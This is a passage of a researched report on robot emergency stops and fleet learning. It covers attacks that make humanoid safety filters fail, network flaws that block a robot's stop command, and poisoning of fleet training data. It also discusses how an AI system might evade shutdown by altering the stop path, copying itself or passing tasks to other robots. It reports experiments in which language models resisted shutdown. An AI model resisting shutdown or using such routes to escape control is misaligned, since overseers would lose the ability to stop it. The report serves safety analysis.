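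Four of the seven filters relax the requirement when the robot can't meet it, so they always produce some command. They failed too, because a command that meets only the relaxed requirement can still let the arm hit something. All seven calculate only the next control step, so a filter may choose a movement that solves the immediate problem but leaves the robot unable to avoid the next collision.

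#### What the experiments found

The team first worked in SPARK, a simulation toolkit for humanoid safety, with a single obstacle. For every filter, their search found at least one combination of errand and obstacle position that made it fail. Because they could place the obstacle wherever it helped the attack, the result shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

The distances reported for this test may be in the wrong unit. In the undisturbed tasks, the robot's closest approach to the obstacle was between 0.0187 and 0.2729 cm, depending on the filter. If centimetres is correct, the robot came within 3 mm of a collision even before anyone added an errand, so the attack only had to remove a tiny margin. If the figures are in metres, the margin was about 2 to 27 cm and the result is considerably stronger.

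The researchers then tried one randomly chosen scenario for each filter on a real Unitree G1. They used only its upper body and kept the obstacle still, partly because a collision could do $50,000 of damage. All seven failures from the simulation happened again on the real robot. Seven trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they make it unlikely that the problem exists only in the simulator.

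The last experiment tested SIREN, the team's program for finding harmful errands. SIREN made 125 simulated attempts in each scenario, which took about an hour on average. In scenarios the team already knew to be vulnerable, 65.5% of SIREN's attempts made the robot fail, compared with 35.2% of errands chosen at random. The paper's abstract says SIREN found three times as many attacks, but the counts are 3,277 for SIREN and 1,760 for random selection, a ratio of 1.86. The text also gives the number of scenarios as 35, but the percentages fit 40.

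The result for random errands may matter more than the one for SIREN. In a vulnerable scenario, about one in three random errands caused a failure, even though nobody had chosen them to do harm. A busy robot could therefore fail in the same way during ordinary use. Not every failure would hurt someone, because the researchers also count robots that get stuck, and their totals don't separate these from collisions.

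Bao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which filter the robot uses, how the maker configured it, where the obstacles are and what the robot's next task is. Someone could learn the settings by buying the same model and studying its software. Learning the robot's next task and submitting an errand at the right moment would be harder in a real hospital. The researchers also left out errors in the robot's perception, which could make an attack fail or cause a collision without an attack. The filters are still in industrial trials and don't yet come as standard on humanoids, so no household robot is known to have this flaw.

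#### What is left if the filter fails

The team didn't attack an emergency stop, and a wired button that cuts the motors' power would have worked in all of these tests. But in the example above, the arm hits the obstacle half a second after the filter intervenes. Few people could see the danger, reach a button and press it in that time, though pressing it later could still prevent a second blow.

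Bao and colleagues suggest a monitor that halts the robot as soon as it touches something, but they note that an ordinary emergency stop may not suit this because it could make a humanoid fall, possibly hitting something else. Their more practical suggestion is to forbid new errands in the middle of a scheduled task. This would make the robot less flexible, but an attacker would find it much harder to choose its starting position. A complete solution would need a filter that checks several steps ahead and always leaves the robot a safe action. Researchers haven't yet achieved this for humanoids.

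Ordinary network security does little against this attack. The request can come through an app as easily as from someone at the bedside, and a login doesn't stop an authorised user from sending it.

### An operator who can't send the stop

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July, describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app. An attacker must be on the same local network as the robot to exploit any of them, so they don't let a distant attacker take over a fleet.

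The flaw that exposes the emergency stop command, CVE-2026-12989, is a missing login on the robot's control page. Anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi can open the page, watch the cameras, drive the robot, and pause, stop or emergency-stop it. Misusing the stop command alone would mostly be a nuisance, although halting a legged robot on a slope or staircase could damage it or hurt someone below.

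CVE-2026-12991 is more serious for safety. The robot and the app cannot cryptographically check that a message is genuine and unaltered. An attacker can use this to disconnect the operator, take over the robot and keep the operator from regaining control. The operator may still have a stop button on the screen, but pressing it does nothing because the request never reaches the robot.

A watchdog might not help either, because an attacker who has taken the operator's place may be able to keep sending the signal it checks for.

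The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-12990, lets someone with a modified app join a session that is already running. The intruder can watch the video and partly control the robot while the operator stays connected and notices nothing, so the operator has no particular reason to use the stop.

INCIBE rates the two flaws that directly affect control 8.7 out of 10 for severity and the hidden session 7.7. It lists no known exploitation of any of them and no fix at the time of publication. Nine months earlier, the agency had published three other flaws in the same robot, one of them critical, in a notice of the same title (2025). Two of the researchers worked on both sets, so the second notice may partly reflect their continued interest in this model.

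The notice doesn't mention a physical stop button. These flaws wouldn't affect a button that cuts the motors' power directly, but somebody would have to walk up to a robot that a stranger was steering to press it. A radio stop button that didn't depend on the robot's Wi-Fi or main computer would be safer to use.

In all three flaws, the attacker interferes only with the stop request. An intruder with the kind of root access that researchers gained on Unitree's robots could also make the main computer ignore a stop message that had arrived.

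### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in federal court in Northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him for his warnings about its robots, including warnings about the emergency stop.

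Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that, according to the complaint, Gruendel pushed for an emergency stop button to protect employees working near the robots. Figure allegedly cooperated at first, then more or less dropped the project. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post about the filing, adds that the company allegedly gave up certification of the stop.

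In the complaint, Gruendel also explains why he thought the button was urgent. In a July 2025 impact test, one robot allegedly hit with 20 times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. In another incident, a malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, just missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel.

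Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Figure hadn't yet filed a response when Kalil wrote about the case.

Gruendel could win his case over why Figure fired him without the court deciding how well the emergency stop worked. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary of the case by the law firm DDG, explains that California law presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint. Figure can try to rebut that presumption.

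The reported allegations don't involve a network, an intruder or a faulty update. If they are true, a management decision left employees near those robots without a reliable stop, and the robots had no certified emergency stop for an attacker to disable.

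## Does two-way communication let a fleet gain abilities quickly?

A maker can copy a new skill to a whole fleet in minutes, and in 2026 experiments, fleets became much more reliable at a task within a working day. But the claim that two-way communication lets robots gain abilities quickly combines three ideas that need separate evidence: copying a skill is fast, acquiring one is fast, and both can happen without human review.

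### Copying a skill

Many newer robots choose their movements with an AI model. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what the robot has learned. A fleet server can send the weights as a file, like any other update, and an identical robot that installs them gains the same skills without practising.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks this gives digital systems a great advantage. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, contrasts them with analog hardware, where knowledge depends on the quirks of one device. Another device can acquire that knowledge only by imitation, which is slow, and the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Identical digital copies can each learn from different data and then average their weights, so every copy benefits from what the others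 learned. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weights.

The numbers for a robot are smaller. Suppose its model has 3 billion weights, stored in 2 bytes each:

3 billion × 2 bytes = 6 GB = 48 billion bits

A 100 Mbit/s connection carries those 48 billion bits in 8 minutes. Stellar Moments, a website's summary of one of Hinton's lectures, puts a spoken sentence at roughly 100 bits. Someone speaking one sentence every three seconds would need about 46 years of nonstop speech to convey as much. The connection is therefore about three million times as fast as speech. The summary quotes Hinton as saying "billions of times", which would require a data-centre link.

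This comparison overstates the robot's advantage, because bits are a poor measure of knowledge. The file is just as large before training, when the weights are random and the robot can't do anything useful. Storing each weight in one byte halves the file, often with little loss of skill. Much of the file covers things a person already knows, such as what a cup looks like. Someone who has packed boxes before may need only one sentence to learn how a new lid closes, while the robot gets a new 6 GB file. Still, the calculation shows that sending a skill takes very little time compared with learning it.

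### How a fleet learns

Robots have learned from each other's experience for about a decade. In 2016 researchers at Google had up to 14 robot arms practise picking up objects and pooled the results of about 800,000 attempts over two months. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that a later system, QT-Opt, trained on more than 580,000 real grasps. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project combined over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and found that data from one kind could help another. This early work showed that pooling experience was useful, but not that a fleet could improve within hours.

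Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, came much closer to showing that. They work at Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI, and they trained with up to 96 two-armed robots. The longest task was to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone into a box and close it, which takes two to three minutes. The loop had five steps:

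1. **Collect.** Each robot tried to pack the box. An operator marked the attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table.
2. **Select.** The server kept recent successes as examples to copy. It used the failures only to work out which examples the robots needed most.
3. **Train.** The servers adjusted the model so that its movements became more like the selected examples.
4. **Send.** The robots received the new weights, and their next attempts supplied more data.
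5. **Test.** Two robots that had supplied no data tried the task 120 times with the finished model.

In this experiment, the training robots ran each new version before anyone had tested it. A careful manufacturer would test each version before sending it out, at least to robots that customers already have.

The selection step is the new part of the method. Suppose a robot drops the charger. The server takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the attempt ended, then searches the successful attempts for moments when the camera pictures and joint positions looked most similar. It usually keeps the ten closest matches, adds a second before and after each, and raises the priority of the movements in them. For each match,

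new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the movement inside the match

with the shares added up if several matches overlap the same movement. The model trains more often on movements with a high priority. A movement that no longer matches any failures loses half its priority after five or six updates, so the training follows the mistakes that the fleet is making now.

### What the experiments found

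AgiBot also ran two smaller experiments with a two-armed robot called the G1, which is unrelated to Unitree's humanoid of the same name. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had robots restock shelves, fold laundry and assemble boxes. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model for eight tasks, including making tea and mixing cocktails.

| Experiment | Robots | Time with the fleet | Result | What people did during training |
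|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 10 | 3 hours | 94% to 98% success in three kinds of task | Corrected robots that were failing |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 4 hours | Average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 | Corrected robots when necessary |
| Yu and colleagues | 96 | About 7 hours | Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% | Labelled attempts, reset tables, watched for danger |

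The phone-packing result is the most impressive. The success rate was 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96, and with 120 trials that difference is unlikely to be luck. But each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also had about six times as much data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 96 robots learn more in one day than 16 robots learn in six. This hardly matters for speed, because a maker with 96 robots gets the data sooner.

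Pan and colleagues directly measured how fleet size affects learning speed. One robot needed 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success at restocking shelves, two needed 126.5 minutes and four needed 71.7. The team calls this near-linear, which overstates the gain. Four robots learned about 2.4 times as fast as one, whereas a linear speedup would have made them four times as fast and cut the time to 43 minutes. Total robot time rose from 174 to 287 minutes.

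The 0.95 that Wang and colleagues report is partly an average of marks for individual steps, where a step that was clumsy or needed a second try earned half a mark. The average on the four long tasks was 0.91. If a robot got each of six steps right 91% of the time, independently, it would complete all six only 57% of the time. The improvement is real, but the score is not the share of drinks served properly.

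None of these fleets taught itself a task from scratch. Wang and colleagues started with 652.5 hours of recordings, about half of them demonstrations by people. In the 96-robot project, human demonstrations followed by human corrections had already brought the average over five tasks to 81.0%. The fleet's own experience then raised it to 97.3%, cutting failures from 19% to under 3%, and the finished model did better than six people who operated the robots remotely. But the fleet's experience made the robots more reliable at tasks that people had chosen and shown them, which is narrower than gaining new abilities.

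The best evidence that the return channel helps a fleet gain abilities faster is a comparison by Pan and colleagues. Eighty more hours of human demonstrations raised a partly trained model's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of practice with the fleet, including human corrections, raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Recordings of the robots' own mistakes were evidently more useful than additional recordings of people doing the job well.

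AgiBot sells robots and took part in all three experiments, so a replication by a group with no commercial stake would be stronger evidence than a fourth result from the company.

### What slows a fleet down

Pooling data can make robots worse. When Yu and colleagues turned off the selection step and trained on all successes equally, the success rate of a 16-robot fleet fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. Even with the selection step on, a fleet of eight did worse than the starting model at two of the tasks, perhaps because a fleet that small hadn't collected varied enough data.

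The choice of method matters too. The same team tried RECAP, a method for learning from robots' experience and human corrections that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) introduced in *π*0.6*. Starting from the same model, RECAP reached 75.0% at packing phones. It did better in AgiBot's eight-task experiment, where it raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.85, so the low phone-packing result may be due more to the setup than to the method.

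Sending new weights more often isn't always better either. With 16 robots, Yu and colleagues got 86.7% when they updated the fleet every 500 training steps, but only 75.0% with updates every 100 steps. They think the robots may have had too little time to gather experience with each version.

The upload is a bigger obstacle than the download. One attempt at packing a phone produced 1.58 GB of data, and each robot finished one about every four minutes. That is about 53 Mbit/s per robot, and roughly 5 Gbit/s for the fleet, which had a dedicated link to its servers. Many home connections couldn't upload one robot's data that fast. The reports that Mayoral-Vilches captured from a Unitree G1 averaged 2.9 kbit/s, and at that rate a single attempt would take 50 days to upload. So a maker can't necessarily train on a robot's work just because the robot sends telemetry. The maker would have to collect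 much more data, or have the robot pick out short pieces worth sending.

People are another bottleneck. The 96 robots completed 24 attempts a minute, and somebody had to label each attempt and reset the table. When the team relied on human corrections instead, adding robots stopped helping on two tasks and lowered the success rate on a third. This may be because the operators couldn't watch so many robots at once.

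Differences between robots limit how far a skill spreads. Even robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and wear, so weights trained on one may suit the others less well. Training on many robots reduces this problem, but it doesn't produce weights that a robot with different arms can use. Each of the three experiments used only one model of robot.

A model can also forget old skills while it learns new ones. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by mixing old and new recordings in about equal parts and by training only the part of the model that produces movements, leaving the part that handles pictures and language unchanged. The trained part has about 300 million weights, which a maker could send over a 100 Mbit/s connection in 48 seconds. Their model improved at eight tasks without losing any of them, but four hours is too short to show whether it would forget over longer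 periods. Pan and colleagues list learning new skills without forgetting old ones as an open question, and Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate model for each task.

Physical testing is probably the hardest step to speed up. Even if a robot passes 120 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.5%. That rate may be acceptable for packing a phone badly, but not for hitting somebody. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous failure happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, a maker would need about 30,000 clean trials. At three minutes each, that is 1,500 hours of robot time, or about 16 hours for 96 robots, plus the time to reset the tables. A large fleet therefore speeds up testing as well as learning. But the results apply to only one version of the model. Wang and colleagues sent out a new version every 50 training steps, and a version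 replaced that quickly can't build up a long safety record.

### When is two-way communication necessary?

Spreading a skill needs only one-way communication. Yu and colleagues tested two robots that had contributed nothing to the training, and they packed phones successfully in 118 of 120 trials. In principle, a satellite could have broadcast the same weights to every robot of that model. A robot whose owner blocks telemetry but allows updates could therefore still receive what other robots had learned.

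Learning from the fleet requires data to flow back to the maker, but that data needn't come from customers. A maker can train on 96 robots in its own building and send the result to 20,000 others. Cutting the return channel from customers' homes would protect their privacy and deprive the maker of unusual situations to learn from, but the robots would still gain abilities quickly unless their owners refused the updates.

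The return path has to be quick only if the maker wants the fleet to improve within hours. In AgiBot's eight-task experiment, half of the recordings were ready for training within 41 seconds, and new weights typically reached a robot in 38 seconds. A technician could instead collect the same kind of data on a disk once a month, and the fleet would improve monthly.

### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means adding training data that makes a model misbehave. A learning fleet is exposed to it because the server trains on whatever the robots send, and an intruder with root access to a robot can falsify its recordings. The intruder doesn't need the maker's signing key, because if the server learns from the false data, the maker will sign the resulting model and send it to every robot.

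In 2018 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this kind of attack on image-recognition software that learned by averaging the contributions of many participants, much as Hinton describes. In a single round of averaging, one dishonest participant taught the shared model to label cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. The model still recognised other pictures well. The system had no effective limit on how far one participant could shift the average. The experiment shows that a few participants can corrupt a shared model, but it didn't involve robots, so it doesn't show how easily they could corrupt a robot's model.

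AgiBot's fleets pool recordings instead of averaging weights. In the 96-robot run, the busiest robot supplied 222 of the 9,834 attempts, or 2.3%. A compromised robot would have supplied a small share of the data, though the selection step could have increased its influence by giving its recordings higher priority.

The filters in that project were meant to remove poor data. The model copied only attempts that an operator had judged successful, which would exclude recordings from a robot that did the job badly. This is a weaker defence against altered recordings, because the operator sees whether the phone is in the box but not what the robot uploads. If customers or their robots supplied the labels, an intruder could falsify those too.

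The team also had to guard against accidental poisoning of the training data. When a robot's control program crashed and restarted, a movement meant for the old program could reach the new one. The data would then have paired pictures with the wrong movements, without any error message. The system prevents this by checking which program each message belongs to. But a compromised robot would pass that check, because its identity is genuine.

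A maker can also cap the share of training data that comes from any one robot or owner, and log where each recording came from so that it can remove a suspect robot's data and retrain from an older version of the model. Testing and a staged rollout will catch a model that has become generally worse, but they may miss a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular object or phrase, because the model behaves normally until a robot encounters it.

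### Has a fleet improved without human review?

"Without human review" can mean several things, because people can check the task, the data, the new model or its test results. In the 96-robot run, people and software divided the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which task to learn | The researchers |
| Whether an attempt succeeded | An operator, every time |
| Which movements to copy most | Software |
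| When to send new weights to the training robots | Software, at an interval the researchers had set |
| Whether the finished model was good enough | The researchers, after 120 trials |

So part of the claim is already true. Software chose what to learn from and passed new weights to working robots, with no mention of anyone approving each version. Wang and colleagues describe a similar automatic loop, in which the robots load the latest weights between attempts. They acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly account for the safety of the robot's movements.

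A fleet can reasonably be said to improve without human review only if software alone decides that a new version is better and installs it on robots that work around people, without anyone looking at the training data, the version or its test results. None of the three AgiBot experiments meets that test. The company calls its robots "deployed", but in the phone-packing run they stood at fixed workstations with operators who labelled every attempt and watched for danger.

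The technical gap is fairly small. Pan and colleagues want an AI model to judge whether an attempt succeeded, which would remove the person who now looks at every attempt. A maker under pressure to save labour would have reason to do this. Resetting the table is harder to automate, but a robot in a warehouse or a home doesn't need anyone to do that, because its ordinary work keeps supplying new attempts. The maker would then have to decide whether to keep a person checking the finished model before it goes to customers' robots, since the learning loop would run without one.

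## Could an AI system use the connection to avoid being stopped?

An AI model that controls a robot, or directs a fleet from a server, could in principle work against the people trying to stop it. The argument that it might succeed has four premises.

| Premise | Does it need a network? |
|---|---|
| The system has a reason to avoid the stop | No |
| It can change some part of the stop path, the chain from a person's request to the removal of motor power | Not if it runs on the robot; a system on a server needs the connection |
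| It can continue elsewhere when one body halts | Yes |
| Nobody notices in time | No, but remote supervision makes it easier to miss something |

Some harms require only part of this. Software on the robot can ignore a stop button without a network connection, and a program on a fleet server can, without interfering with the stop path, keep running after a robot halts.

The full argument needs all four premises to hold, and they aren't independent, because a more capable system would make several of them more likely at once. The chance that all four hold is therefore higher than the product of their separate chances, which would be 1 in 10,000 if each were 10%.

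### Why a machine might avoid being switched off

The usual argument that an AI system would resist being stopped is based on the system's goal and doesn't assume that machines fear death. The AI researcher Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot built only to play chess and argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off and try to copy itself to other machines. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains that a robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. Roboticists often answer safety worries by saying they can unplug the machine. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) replies that a robot trying to win as many games as possible would have a reason to protect its plug.

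Philosophers call such a reason instrumental because staying on is only a means to something else. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The website Human Progress objects that this argument treats AI too much like an evolved animal, since people set the goals of a properly designed system and can make them conditional. But the chess robot doesn't need an evolved instinct, only a goal that it can't reach while it is off. Human Progress is right that the wording of the goal matters. A robot whose goal is to deliver medicine unless someone presses the button has nothing left to achieve once the button is pressed, but it may still have a reason to keep people from pressing it.

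Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system can have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on may help with one goal and conflict with another, so the argument needs further assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one counts. His main target is the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival, and he notes that a catastrophe on that scale would prevent a system from achieving most goals it might have. This point is less reassuring about robots, because a robot can injure someone and still achieve its goal. For example, it could break a person's arm and still deliver medicine to a patient.

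### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would benefit from leaving its off switch alone. Russell was one of the four researchers. Their imaginary robot aims to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
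- It can defer, meaning that it proposes the act and waits. The human then either allows the act or switches the robot off.

If the human always judges correctly, deferring to the human is never worse than the other choices. The human allows the act only if it is good and presses the switch only if it is bad, so a press gives the robot useful information. This remains true even if the robot is almost certain that the act is good.

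People make mistakes, however. Suppose the act is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the human judges rightly 70% of the time. If p is the robot's confidence that the act is good, then

acting = 10p − 20(1 − p)

deferring = 0.7 × 10p − 0.3 × 20(1 − p)

The second formula reflects that the human allows 70% of good acts and, by mistake, 30% of bad ones.

| Robot's confidence | Acting | Deferring | Switching itself off | Best choice |
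|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8 | −0.8 | 0 | Switch itself off |
| 60% | −2 | 1.8 | 0 | Defer |
| 90% | 7 | 5.7 | 0 | Act |

The robot starts to bypass the human when it is about 82% confident. A more reliable human would raise that threshold. For a robot that is 99% confident, deferring is best only if the human is right at least 98% of the time.

Bypassing the human is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't be able to switch the car off. But the robot may be overconfident. If it is 90% confident about acts that turn out to be good only 60% of the time, it will act and lose 2 on average, when deferring to the human would have gained 1.8.

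Higher stakes also favor deferring. If a bad act is worth −200 instead of −20, because it would injure someone, then at 90% confidence acting is worth −11 and deferring 0.3. A heavy robot that weighs injuries properly should defer even when it is fairly confident that acting is right.

In the researchers' simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but, beyond a certain point, made it less useful, so a maker can't solve the problem by making its robots unsure of everything. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a household humanoid would. The game also covers only one decision, in which the human's response is the robot's only new source of information. The researchers acknowledge that a robot with another source might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding.

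*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that the machine might misunderstand the human. In one example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because there is a one in ten chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, and she would then refuse it. The gain from asking is so small that Rob would do better to book at once if it misheard more than about 1.2% of her answers. Speech recognition in a noisy factory could easily be that unreliable. A button press is much clearer, although a robot might still treat it as an accident.

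Neth also describes machines that could rationally avoid asking even if they received every answer correctly. One kind gives extra weight to the worst case, so the risk of misleading information can outweigh the expected benefit of learning more. Another takes into account that it might reason badly from what it learns.

Today's robots don't make these calculations explicitly. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, obviously corresponds to such rules. The game is better evidence of what a consistent goal-seeking machine would gain by deferring than of how a particular robot will behave.

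### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) doesn't assume that the machine shares people's goals. The problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition is needed because a machine that does nothing useful is easy to make safe.

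His first theorem shows that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press if it meets six conditions, including having consistent preferences and thinking at least one step ahead. Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0. If the chance of a press is 30% when the agent leaves the button alone and 10% when it interferes, leaving it alone is worth 7 on average and interfering is worth 9.

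Thornley's second theorem shows why it is hard to build an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in each run, and prefers more facts to fewer in both short runs and long ones. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and an agent that can rank every pair consistently can be indifferent about at most six of them, which leaves at least 30 in which it has a reason to influence the button.

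The third theorem is that an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will in some cases also give up something now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more. A robot that plans a whole shift therefore has more reason to interfere with the button than one that plans only its next movement.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the effect of a human's request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. It might care about the request itself, or take it as a sign that continuing would do harm, as in the off-switch game.

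Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. He doubts that anyone could be confident the training had worked in all likely circumstances, because researchers understand so little about how these systems work internally. Thorstad is more optimistic. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal will probably not steal an albino snake, even if its training never included one, and may similarly learn to honour unfamiliar requests to shut down.

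He is probably right that a well-trained model would usually stop when asked. That may be enough for a chatbot, but in a fleet of 20,000 heavy robots, even rare failures to stop would happen regularly. Thornley's demand for stronger assurance is reasonable for such a fleet, though the assurance could come from the robots' hardware.

Researchers have also tried training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small simulated grids to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random how long the game lasted. Thorstad thinks this reduces performance too much. If a short game offered one coin and a long game offered ten, an ordinary agent would choose the long game, while an agent that chose each length half the time would average 5.5 coins. The same training might remove a robot's reason to recharge its battery along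 with its reason to avoid a stop button.

### Do current models resist being shut down?

Some AI systems have avoided being shut down in experiments. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter et al. (2026) gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the study covered thirteen models, and the three most capable avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had not been told to allow it. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4.

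Schlatter et al. also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A robot maker would naturally put such an instruction in the system prompt.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog interfered with its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The model did so less often when told to allow shutdown.

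Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the behaviour of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the related software test to unclear instructions. The model had been told both to solve the maths problems and to allow shutdown, and its written reasoning showed that it was trying to finish the problems. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown came first, the model complied in all 1,000 trials. It still did so when they added that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time when the request came after it had finished the maths. The clearer wording also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model.

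This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive in that test. Google DeepMind has an interest in showing that its model is safe, but its researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even 1,000 trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.3%. If people stopped each of 20,000 robots once a day, that rate would mean 60 failures a day.

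A commenter on the post argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly the instrumental reasoning that people worry about. That is fair, because the chess robot doesn't need a general drive to survive either. The cause of the avoidance makes little difference to someone standing beside a moving robot, but it matters to the maker, which can correct an ambiguous instruction more easily than a tendency that appears across many tasks.

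Some language models that could control a robot act as if they had a reason to avoid being stopped, though this depends heavily on their instructions. There is much less reason to expect this of a model that only turns camera pictures into the next few movements. More capable systems will probably take on longer tasks, which gives them more reason to avoid an interruption, although better training could offset this. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports research in which models tried to prevent the shutdown of other models. This tendency would matter more in a fleet than in a single robot.

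### Can the system reach the stop?

If an AI system has a reason to avoid being stopped, that reason is harmless as long as the system can't act on it. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that has no information that people can shut it down and no way to prevent them from doing so. Any goals one attributes to it therefore have no effect on whether it stops.

Many robot-control models are in a similar position because they can only produce movements and can't edit files or change settings. But a language model that can run programs on the robot's main computer can alter whatever its permissions allow. On the Unitree G1, this could include any stop that depends on the walking software, but not a wired button that cuts motor power through a relay. The maths experiments can't show how a model would fare against such a button, because their shutdown mechanism was only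 software.

A model on the fleet server can send updates or change safety settings without breaking into anything if its account already has those permissions. A maker that lets an AI system write, sign and release software without review gives that system access to every part of the stop path that an update can change.

A robot with arms and legs could also interfere with a stop without software access or a network, by walking away from the person trying to reach its button or blocking the way. A radio stop button solves much of this problem. Thornley includes promises and threats among the ways an advanced agent might prevent shutdown. A robot that can talk might also persuade someone to reset its emergency stop.

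Whether an AI system could use the connection to avoid being stopped depends, for today's robots, more on the robot's design than on the AI. It can do so where the only stop is a message to the main computer and the model has broad permissions there, but not where a simple circuit removes power. A more capable system would be better at finding flaws in a programmable safety controller, and its owner may give it wider permissions because it is useful. Wired stops should keep most of their value as AI improves, because software can't close the contacts that a pressed button holds open.

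### A stopped robot and a running program

An emergency stop halts a robot's body but may leave its main computer and radio running, which helps the operator find out what went wrong. If the AI model runs on a server, stopping the robot doesn't stop the model.

Ordinary fleet software can continue a dangerous task after an emergency stop, even if no AI is trying to avoid being stopped. Suppose a warehouse worker stops a robot because someone has fallen in the aisle ahead. The robot stops, but the fleet server records an unfinished delivery and sends another robot down the same aisle. To prevent this, the server has to suspend the task when a robot reports an emergency stop, and keep it suspended until a person releases it.

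An AI system could also try to continue by copying itself, as Omohundro imagined. The time this takes depends on the model's size and the connection:

| Model, stored at 2 bytes per weight | Connection | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights (6 GB) | 20 Mbit/s home upload | 40 minutes |
| 1 trillion weights (2 TB) | 100 Mbit/s | About 44 hours |
| 1 trillion weights (2 TB) | 10 Gbit/s data-centre link | About 27 minutes |

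The copy would also need a suitable computer and permission to use it. To move anything, it would need another robot that accepted its commands.

In a fleet, the maker has already installed the same model on every robot to share skills, so a stopped robot only needs to pass on its unfinished task, which might take a few kilobytes of text. If robots can leave each other messages, directly or through the server, another robot can continue the task after the first one is stopped.

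If an AI system's goal is to get a delivery made and another robot will make it, the system has less reason to resist when one robot is stopped. It has a stronger reason to avoid a server shutdown or a remote stop that halts every robot at once.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 software agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files (METR, 2026). This is a reason to test whether robots that are supposed to be isolated actually are. It isn't evidence that robots would coordinate to avoid a stop, because the agents were taking part in a computer-security incident and had no bodies or emergency stops.

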